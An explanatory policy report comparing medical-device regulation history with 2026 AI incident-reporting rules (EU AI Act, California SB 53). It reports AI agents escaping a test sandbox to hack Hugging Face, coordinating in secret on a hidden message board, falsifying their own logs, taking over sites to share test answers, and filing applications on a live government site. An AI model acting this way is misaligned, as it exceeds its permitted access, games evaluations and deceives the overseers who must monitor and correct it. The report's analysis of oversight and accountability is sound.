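Reuters also found 16 reports of AI-assisted Medtronic heart monitors failing to detect abnormal rhythms. None of the reports described an injury. Medtronic reviewed the cases and concluded that its device had missed only one event, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). The company blamed some of the others on user confusion or problems displaying data. Medtronic holds most of the information needed to check its conclusion, as AECL did in the 1980s.

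### Software that advises and software that acts

Some medical AI does not need the FDA's permission, because in 2016 Congress excluded certain software from the legal definition of a device, including some programs that advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA issued new guidance on this kind of software, called clinical decision support, in January 2026. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) says that the guidance more clearly separates decision support that is a device from decision support that is not, and that the software of autonomous agents falls under FDA regulation.

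The FDA does not check the accuracy of excluded software before sale, and the manufacturer has no duty to report adverse events. The exclusion makes sense if clinicians check the software's advice, as they might check a textbook's. But people tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when it is wrong, a habit known as automation bias, and a clinician who could review the reasons for a recommendation but seldom does is a weak safeguard. Even a deliberate check can miss an error, as the physicists' first review did in Panama.

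An autonomous system lacks even that safeguard. Utah is piloting an AI agent that processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions, covering 192 drugs. In Congress, a 2025 bill, H.R. 238, would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescribing practitioner if it had the necessary government authorisation. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. The FDA regulates products but not the practice of medicine, so a state can treat the use of an AI system as medical practice even if the FDA would treat the system as a device.

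LaRocco and colleagues argue that such a system should at least pass a case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That confidence has to be calibrated, so that decisions made with 95 percent confidence are right about 95 percent of the time. If the system handled 1,000 renewals at that level of confidence but got only 85 percent right, it would make 150 mistakes instead of the expected 50, and no one would be checking. They also want the system to distinguish cases that are difficult for anyone from cases unlike its training data, and to record its reasoning for each decision. They accept that a system meeting these conditions would not be very autonomous, and consider that the right result.

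A survey asked 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, three quarters of them physicians, whether they supported letting AI prescribe without a clinician's approval. Support was 5 percent or less for any new prescription and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was 23.5 percent for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which is closest to what Utah is trying. The researchers recruited through email lists at several institutions, so the sample may not be typical, and clinicians have a professional interest in keeping control of prescribing. The survey did not measure how often an AI system would be wrong.

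There is little direct evidence on that question. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical AI that carries out multi-step tasks and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small panels of experts. LaRocco and colleagues knew of only one published trial that had followed patients while an AI system prescribed for them, and in that trial physicians could veto the system's decisions.

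### Lighter rules and old gaps

Supporters of change control plans can argue that leaving a model unchanged is also dangerous. Wu and colleagues mention a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed much worse at a new hospital than its developer had reported. If every retraining needs a new submission, companies have a reason to keep a model they know how to improve. The FDA has also said it considers a patient's inability to get a potentially life-saving treatment a safety concern.

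Kim replies that the FDA is moving its scrutiny from before sale to after sale, where its record is poor. Kim also argues that change control plans suit ordinary software much better than learned models. A programmer usually knows what an update will change. In one experiment, however, researchers repeatedly retrained a language model with different random starting values in its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

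This is a good reason not to trust a retrained model just because it resembles the old one, but it is a weaker objection to change control plans, which require the company to test the new version and discard it if it fails. Kim also goes too far in describing 510(k) as a route with no testing requirements. The law lets reviewers ask for data when they need it to judge whether a device is equivalent, and the FDA has to consider every planned change before authorising a plan. But Kim is right that no binding standard says how large or how varied the test data must be, which was the weak point in the feeding-tube example.

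Kim proposes three reforms. Congress could require an AI device to perform at least as well as the older device it cites, on recent data that its developers did not use for training. It could have the FDA regulate medical AI as a drug. Companies must test drugs on patients because nobody can predict their effects from their structure. Kim concedes that the FDA's drug centre lacks expertise in software and would struggle with frequent updates. Congress could also create a new FDA centre for medical AI, which Kim prefers in the long run. The test against an older device looks the most practical, since it would close the largest gap without a new agency or legal category.

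Any of these would still need people to enforce it. The FDA does not intend to re-review changes that follow a company's plan, so it relies on the company to run its tests honestly and on FDA staff to notice when something goes wrong. According to Tom's Hardware, insiders told Reuters that 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit had left or lost their jobs in the recent cuts. If a company misjudges a retrained model, the FDA may well find out from an inspection or an adverse event report, as it did with the devices of the 1980s.

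## Rules for AI agents before and after the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The European Union and California already required AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that were not yet in force. California officials decided that the break-in fell below their threshold. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covered it.

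### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk". One of these, in Article 55, is to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on such models. Under the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

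- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not set a number of days for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice does. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP, a law firm. For other harm it may have up to 15 days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that these periods start when the company becomes aware of the incident, and that a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause is enough. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident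 Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what each report must contain. A company that doesn't sign the code can show another way that it complies with the Act.

The code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. This mismatch became important in July 2026.

These duties under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, a delay meant to give companies time to adjust (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a few weeks before enforcement became possible. When its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

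### Four triggers in three American states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

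California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The examples in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Harm required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or takes a copy. | Death or bodily injury | A thief uses a stolen model to sabotage a hospital, and one patient is hurt. |
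| A catastrophic risk comes true. | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | An agent carries out a cyberattack that no human is supervising and causes $1.2 billion in damage. |
| The developer loses control of a model. | Death or bodily injury | An agent escapes its developer's control and injures one person. |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. | None, but the deception must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. | A model hides from its monitors while it prepares an attack on a power grid. |

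A risk is catastrophic only if the model could do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

A single injury is enough to require a report if the developer has lost control of the model, although news reports often apply the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion to the whole law. By contrast, if an agent destroyed $900 million worth of a company's data without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

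The deception trigger also excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer that tests whether its model will lie to its monitors therefore does not have to report lies the test elicits.

New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Their laws differ from California's mainly in timing and in how outsiders check compliance.

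| State | Signed | Reporting takes effect | Deadline | First summary of incidents | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | September 2025 | January 2026 | 15 days from discovery | 2027 | None |
| New York | Final version in March 2026 | January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2028 | None |
| Illinois | July 2026 | January 2027 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2029 | Every year from 2028 |

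All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. CalMatters (2025) noted that California would share their contents with the governor and legislators, possibly after removing anything a company calls a trade secret. The public will see only periodic summaries.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. If a company failed to report an incident that caused $1 billion in damage, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.1 percent of the damage. New York had planned penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

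SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety plans. This duty led to the law's first public test, within about six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its plan. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Six months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

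### Who found the intrusions

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for information about the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without help, and described it publicly on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realized days later that the agents were its own.

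Several other incidents came to light over the next three months. The table shows how each one did.

| Incident | Who found or revealed it | Whom the company told, and when |
|---|---|---|
| May: OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers. | Outside researchers. Reuters linked OpenAI to the German site in early September. | OpenAI disclosed neither until researchers had found them. It filed no formal report on RubyGems with the EU. |
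| July: OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face | OpenAI told the public in July. It also informed the EU's AI Office and, according to a spokesperson, law enforcement. |
| 2026: An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. | OpenAI | OpenAI waited a month, then emailed a general government inbox. |
| 2026: Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. | Anthropic | Anthropic made them public between 30 July and 9 September. |
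| May and August: An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. | Anthropic | Anthropic told the government, and the public in October. |
| July: An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic told the police in early October. |
| 2026: Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. | The Wall Street Journal, which asked Google about it | Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. |
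| 2026: A Meta model broke into another company's system during a test. | Meta | Meta disclosed it shortly after OpenAI's announcement. |

The accounts of the German wiki and RubyGems incidents come from an MIT Technology Review article, as summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the Medicare portal and Gemini incidents. The incidents vary greatly in seriousness. For example, the State Department processed none of the visa applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

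The false police tip shows that a short reporting deadline doesn't help a company notice an incident sooner. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, then about a week to tell the police. A 72-hour rule, even if it had covered such an incident, would have shortened only that week. The police complained about the whole delay, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

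These cases are almost certainly not a complete list. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents, though most may well be trivial. In July, KQED pointed out that other developers' silence did not mean their models had stayed within the systems they were allowed to use.

### The companies' accounts

OpenAI said the break-in showed a need for better-aligned models, stronger protections during tests and closer monitoring. It published a technical report and invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that agents were secretly using to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that the agents were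 mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI had originally said they thought Hugging Face might hold the answers.

The investigators had agreed to significant limits. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, and OpenAI kept the final say over what they published. They could therefore explain in some detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode AI, said that what OpenAI knew and when was "an open question".

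Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. The account is fairly candid, but Anthropic chose the questions, and outsiders have to rely on its description of the evidence.

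OpenAI apologised to Australia. It said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. His conclusion is easy to accept for three of the four triggers. Nobody had reported a death or injury, which rules out the triggers for theft and loss of control. The damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, and even if that were the cost of the attack, it would be a tenth of that amount.

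The deception trigger is harder to judge. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than that and arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception.

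The requirement that the deception demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk" is harder to meet. The risk has to be of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a search for information about a test is weak evidence of that. The incident could arguably still qualify, because hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, and the law names both unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control as routes to catastrophe. The state's conclusion is defensible, though less obvious than most coverage suggests.

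OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the break-in arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report this break-in, but that a developer might not have to report the next one.

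Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers tests run before a model's release. Some argue that its research exemption excludes these tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act's preamble suggests otherwise, because it calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create duties. The exemption argument may also apply to only some of the models involved. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that it did not regard Sol as pre-release.

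In the RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Because the threshold is so uncertain, it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the rule or the rule did not apply.

### The official response up to December 2026

The table marks each step as binding, voluntary or pending. A binding demand for information does not mean that anyone has found a violation.

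| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June | A US executive order calls for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. | Voluntary |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. | Binding |
| July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the break-in. | Voluntary |
| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. | Binding |
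| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve its records. | Pending inquiry |
| 20 August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI. | Binding demand, inquiry pending |
| 29 September | The White House releases an accord on controls and audits, signed by six companies. | Voluntary |
| 30 September | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI. | Binding demand, inquiry pending |
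| Early October | A White House task force says developers must disclose incidents immediately. | No clear legal duty, reporting process pending |
| Mid-October | NIST and two partner agencies publish practices for handling agent incidents. | Voluntary |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. | Pending inquiry under a binding law |
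| 16 October | Politico publishes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. | Pending, as a draft |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI. | Pending |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. | Pending |

The strongest federal action came before the break-in. The June order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but within weeks the government had forced one company to withdraw its best models and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. These steps controlled who could use a model but did not require a developer to tell anyone what its agents had done during a test, and no other federal law clearly did.

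After the break-in, federal officials relied mainly on persuasion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes the accord as self-regulation and mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

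Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications in October prompted a firmer tone from the White House. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. The government did not yet have a process for receiving these reports, and days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing one.

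The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency jointly published their practices. These have no legal force, but they describe the problem much more precisely than the state laws do. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight set by its operator. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event is a different kind of incident.

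The Hugging Face break-in easily fits this definition. The visa applications probably do too, since the agent was working on a practice form and switched to the real website when the form failed to load. The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. They ask developers to share information about both kinds of event, preserve the evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

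Anthropic's draft bill would have put some federal duties into law, but safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

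The EU moved from voluntary disclosure to formal questions in about three months. The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, so it asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month. The investigations would probably have to settle whether the AI Act covers tests before release.

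### Suing under older laws

Since the reporting laws had not clearly applied, state officials turned to laws written for other purposes. The 15 attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data-privacy statutes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in early September and sued in November. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. This is still an allegation, but if a court agrees, OpenAI could face consequences for an incident that the state's AI law did not require it to report.

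Consumer protection law is poorly suited to this case because legislators wrote it to catch companies that cheat their customers, and Hugging Face was not cheated as a customer. Investigators also get less help from it than they would from a law designed for AI incidents.

Criminal law may not work either. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson (2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*) that he would not look to that law as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagreed, arguing that only the first company this happened to could claim it didn't know its agents might behave this way. That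 seems a stronger argument for negligence than for a crime, because a company can know that agents sometimes break in without knowing about a particular break-in.

A victim could also sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, saw plausible grounds for claiming that OpenAI should have used stronger containment and more monitoring. Hugging Face decided not to sue, and Delangue cited a lack of resources. The owners of a small wiki would be even less likely to have the resources for a lawsuit.

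### Objections to wider duties

California had considered a broader law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required wider incident reporting, annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress had written to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, now believes it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He may be right, but nobody can test the claim, and he was running for Congress partly on this record. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna would prefer federal regulation.

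OpenAI changed its position on state regulation. In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if state rules had held back the aerospace industry. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a year later the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. The break-in is the obvious explanation, but a company already under investigation also has reasons to look cooperative, and OpenAI may find new duties easier to meet than its smaller rivals would.

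A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is a reasonable concern. If developers really have tens of thousands of incidents, a duty to report all of them could overwhelm a small office with trivial cases, and the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit would have little time for anything else. But that doesn't necessarily justify the present threshold, because a better one could exclude almost all of those incidents and still include agents that break into another company's computers.

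Confidentiality is harder to resolve. A useful report explains what failed, what the engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that the same details would help a plaintiff or prosecutor, so a company's lawyers may want to write as little as possible. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may help with the Commission, but it does not stop anyone else from using the facts in a report. California's lawsuit will probably make companies more cautious about voluntary disclosure, even if it also gives them good reason to improve security.

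## How far device history predicts the course of AI agent rules

The EU's duty to report serious AI incidents took effect about nine months before OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May 2026. Device manufacturers had no duty to report injuries until 1984, long after devices had begun to kill people. By that comparison, lawmakers have acted much earlier on AI, but the dates for all the main episodes are less reassuring.

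| Episode | First harm or warning | First official action | Binding rule in effect | Breaking it had consequences | Wait for the rule | Wait for consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalkon Shield and the 1976 device law | Late 1970, when it went on sale | 1973, Senate testimony | May 1976 | September 1983 at the earliest, for devices already on sale | 5½ years | Over 7 years |
| Adverse event reports by manufacturers | September 1970, Cooper report | May 1976, Congress authorises a rule | December 1984 | Still weak in 1989 | 14 years | Over 4 years |
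| Device software, from GAO's warning | August 1981 | January 1982, FDA task force reports | June 1997 | June 1998 | 16 years | 1 year |
| Therac-25 overdoses | June 1985 | November 1985, Canada asks for an interlock | June 1997 | June 1998 | 12 years | 1 year |
| Multidata's planning software | April 1993, first bad inspection | July 1998, warning letter | Already in force | May 2003 | None | 10 years |
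| Baxter's infusion pumps | 1999 | 1999, FDA starts working with Baxter | Already in force | 2005, seizure | None | 6 years |
| Device cybersecurity | 2008, defibrillator demonstration | June 2013, FDA alert | March 2023 | October 2023 | 15 years | 6 months |
| EU duty to report AI incidents | May 2026 | The rule itself | August 2025 | Penalties possible since August 2026, none known | None | 16 months so far |
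| California's SB 53 | May 2026 | The rule itself | January 2026 | No known penalty | None | 11 months so far |

The last column measures the wait from the day the rule took effect. For Multidata and Baxter, the rule was already in force, so the wait starts when their problems first came to light.

The two software rows end with the same rule, design controls, which the FDA began enforcing 13 years after the first Therac-25 overdose. That interval does not measure how long the agency took to respond to the accidents, because they were probably not the main reason for the rule. The FDA's most direct response, its advice to stop routine use of the machine, came 20 months after the first overdose.

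Most of the delay came after officials had noticed the problem. The FDA's task force reported on software five months after GAO's warning, but the binding rule took another 15 years. Mandatory adverse event reporting took eight and a half years from the day Congress authorised a rule. If AI agents follow the same pattern, governments will respond to an incident quickly with letters, hearings and inquiries, but impose new duties much more slowly. The first five months after the July 2026 break-in fit this pattern fairly well, with subpoenas, a voluntary accord and a lawsuit, but no clear federal duty to report.

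### The same waits in doublings

A year's delay matters more if the technology changes quickly. METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not how long the agent works (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

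A wait of *m* months therefore contains *m*/3.6 doublings, and the task length grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6).

| Wait | Months | Doublings | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace period for device security | 6 | 1.7 | 3 hours |
| Transition year for design controls, or the EU's delay before enforcement | 12 | 3.3 | 10 hours |
| First Therac-25 overdose to the advice to stop | 20 | 5.6 | 47 hours |
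| First talks with Baxter to the seizure | 72 | 20 | 120 years |
| First Therac-25 overdose to enforced design controls | 156 | 43 | Over a billion years |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast, as the last two rows show. Even the 20-month figure depends heavily on the rate. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days for its whole measurement period. At those rates, task length would multiply by about 25 or 9, respectively, over 20 months, rather than 47.

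Other researchers have tested the measure itself:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in the human completion times that METR treats as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less reliable, and one plausible kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
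- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Equal numbers of doublings are not always equal amounts of progress.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

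Naam's criticism matters most here, because rules have to deal with agents doing real work. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. But agents can cause trouble without being good at ordinary office work, and METR's tasks include cybersecurity, the skill that OpenAI was testing when its agents got out.

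The calculation is more useful for judging how long evidence stays relevant than for judging danger, which task length does not measure. The Therac-25 in February 1987 was largely the same machine as in June 1985, with some repairs, so investigators could still learn a great deal about it from the first overdose. An AI regulator that took 20 months to reach a conclusion might well be describing a model that its developer had already replaced.

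### Accidents that never happened

The table includes each device episode because someone was hurt or because researchers or inspectors found a problem. A rule that prevented such problems would leave historians little to write about.

A history that starts from accidents can greatly overstate the share of rules that were reactive. Suppose regulators faced 20 hazards and wrote a rule in time for 10 of them, and 8 of those early rules prevented all accidents. A historian who began with accidents would find the other 12 hazards, see that 10 of them had late rules, and conclude that 83 percent of rules were reactive. The true figure would be 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for devices. Between 1976 and 1982, the FDA found 333 submissions not equivalent to older devices, but we can't tell how many of those products would have injured someone.

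Comparing similar cases sometimes reveals harm that was prevented. The Therac-20 contained the same editing error as the Therac-25, but on the Therac-20 it only blew fuses. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market using the review that Congress had created in 1938 after the elixir sulfanilamide deaths. A rule written in response to one drug disaster was therefore already in place to prevent another.

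Hindsight also makes the waits in the table look longer. After an accident, it is usually possible to find someone who warned of it, and GAO's 1981 warning now looks prescient. The table omits warnings that were not followed by accidents, and a regulator who had acted on all of those would have wasted a lot of effort.

Leaving out waits that never ended creates the opposite bias. By 1987, the FDA had issued none of the roughly 1,100 performance standards that the 1976 law called for, and Congress dropped the requirement in 1990. The table omits these standards because they have no third date. So the record probably overstates how often rules come after harm, but not necessarily how long people wait for them.

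### When disasters change policy

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes the idea that regulation follows disaster as a commonplace among scholars. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event angers the public, and elected officials respond with a law. The event may be an industrial disaster, such as the Bhopal gas leak, or a publication, such as Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the food and drug law of 1906. The defibrillator demonstration of 2008 has more in common with such publications than with an accident.

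The bill that became the 1938 Act was already years old when the elixir deaths occurred, though the Act is usually described as a simple response to tragedy. FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) says that most of the arguments over the bill had been resolved by 1937 and that Congress had stalled. After the deaths, an official report described them as avoidable and asked for a change in the law. Congress redrafted the bill, and President Roosevelt signed it eight months after the first deaths, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*. That was much shorter than the wait for any device rule in the table, probably largely because the bill already existed.

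Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. News coverage and the extent of the damage were both associated with greater attention to the problem, according to a summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. Attention does not always produce a law, however. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* examines what else has to be present, including public concern, groups that campaign on the issue and existing policy ideas. Expert knowledge may not be enough. Birkland notes that professionals know about the earthquake threat outside California, but the public is much less aware of it.

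The July 2026 break-in met several of these conditions. It received wide coverage, groups such as Encode AI were already campaigning, and California had a detailed earlier bill in SB 1047. But it did not cause damage on the scale of the elixir or the Dalkon Shield. Birkland's findings would therefore predict plenty of attention and a weaker push for new law, which is roughly what had happened by December. One case cannot confirm a theory, though, and *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, cautions that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

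Disasters also affect what a law covers, as the 1938 Act's different treatment of drugs and devices showed. The Institute of Medicine's *History of Medical-Device Legislation and Regulation in the United States* (2011) describes the FDA's later powers as a patchwork, usually added after someone had shown or alleged a deficiency. Congress often dealt with a problem in one field without asking whether the other had it too, which is why it gave the FDA more power to order device recalls than drug recalls.

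A response to one disaster can weaken protection against another. Birkland found that the shift towards homeland security after the September 11 attacks reduced attention to natural hazards, which contributed to the government's failures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Rules written after July 2026 could similarly concentrate on hacking during tests and neglect other things agents can do.

### Where agents differ from devices

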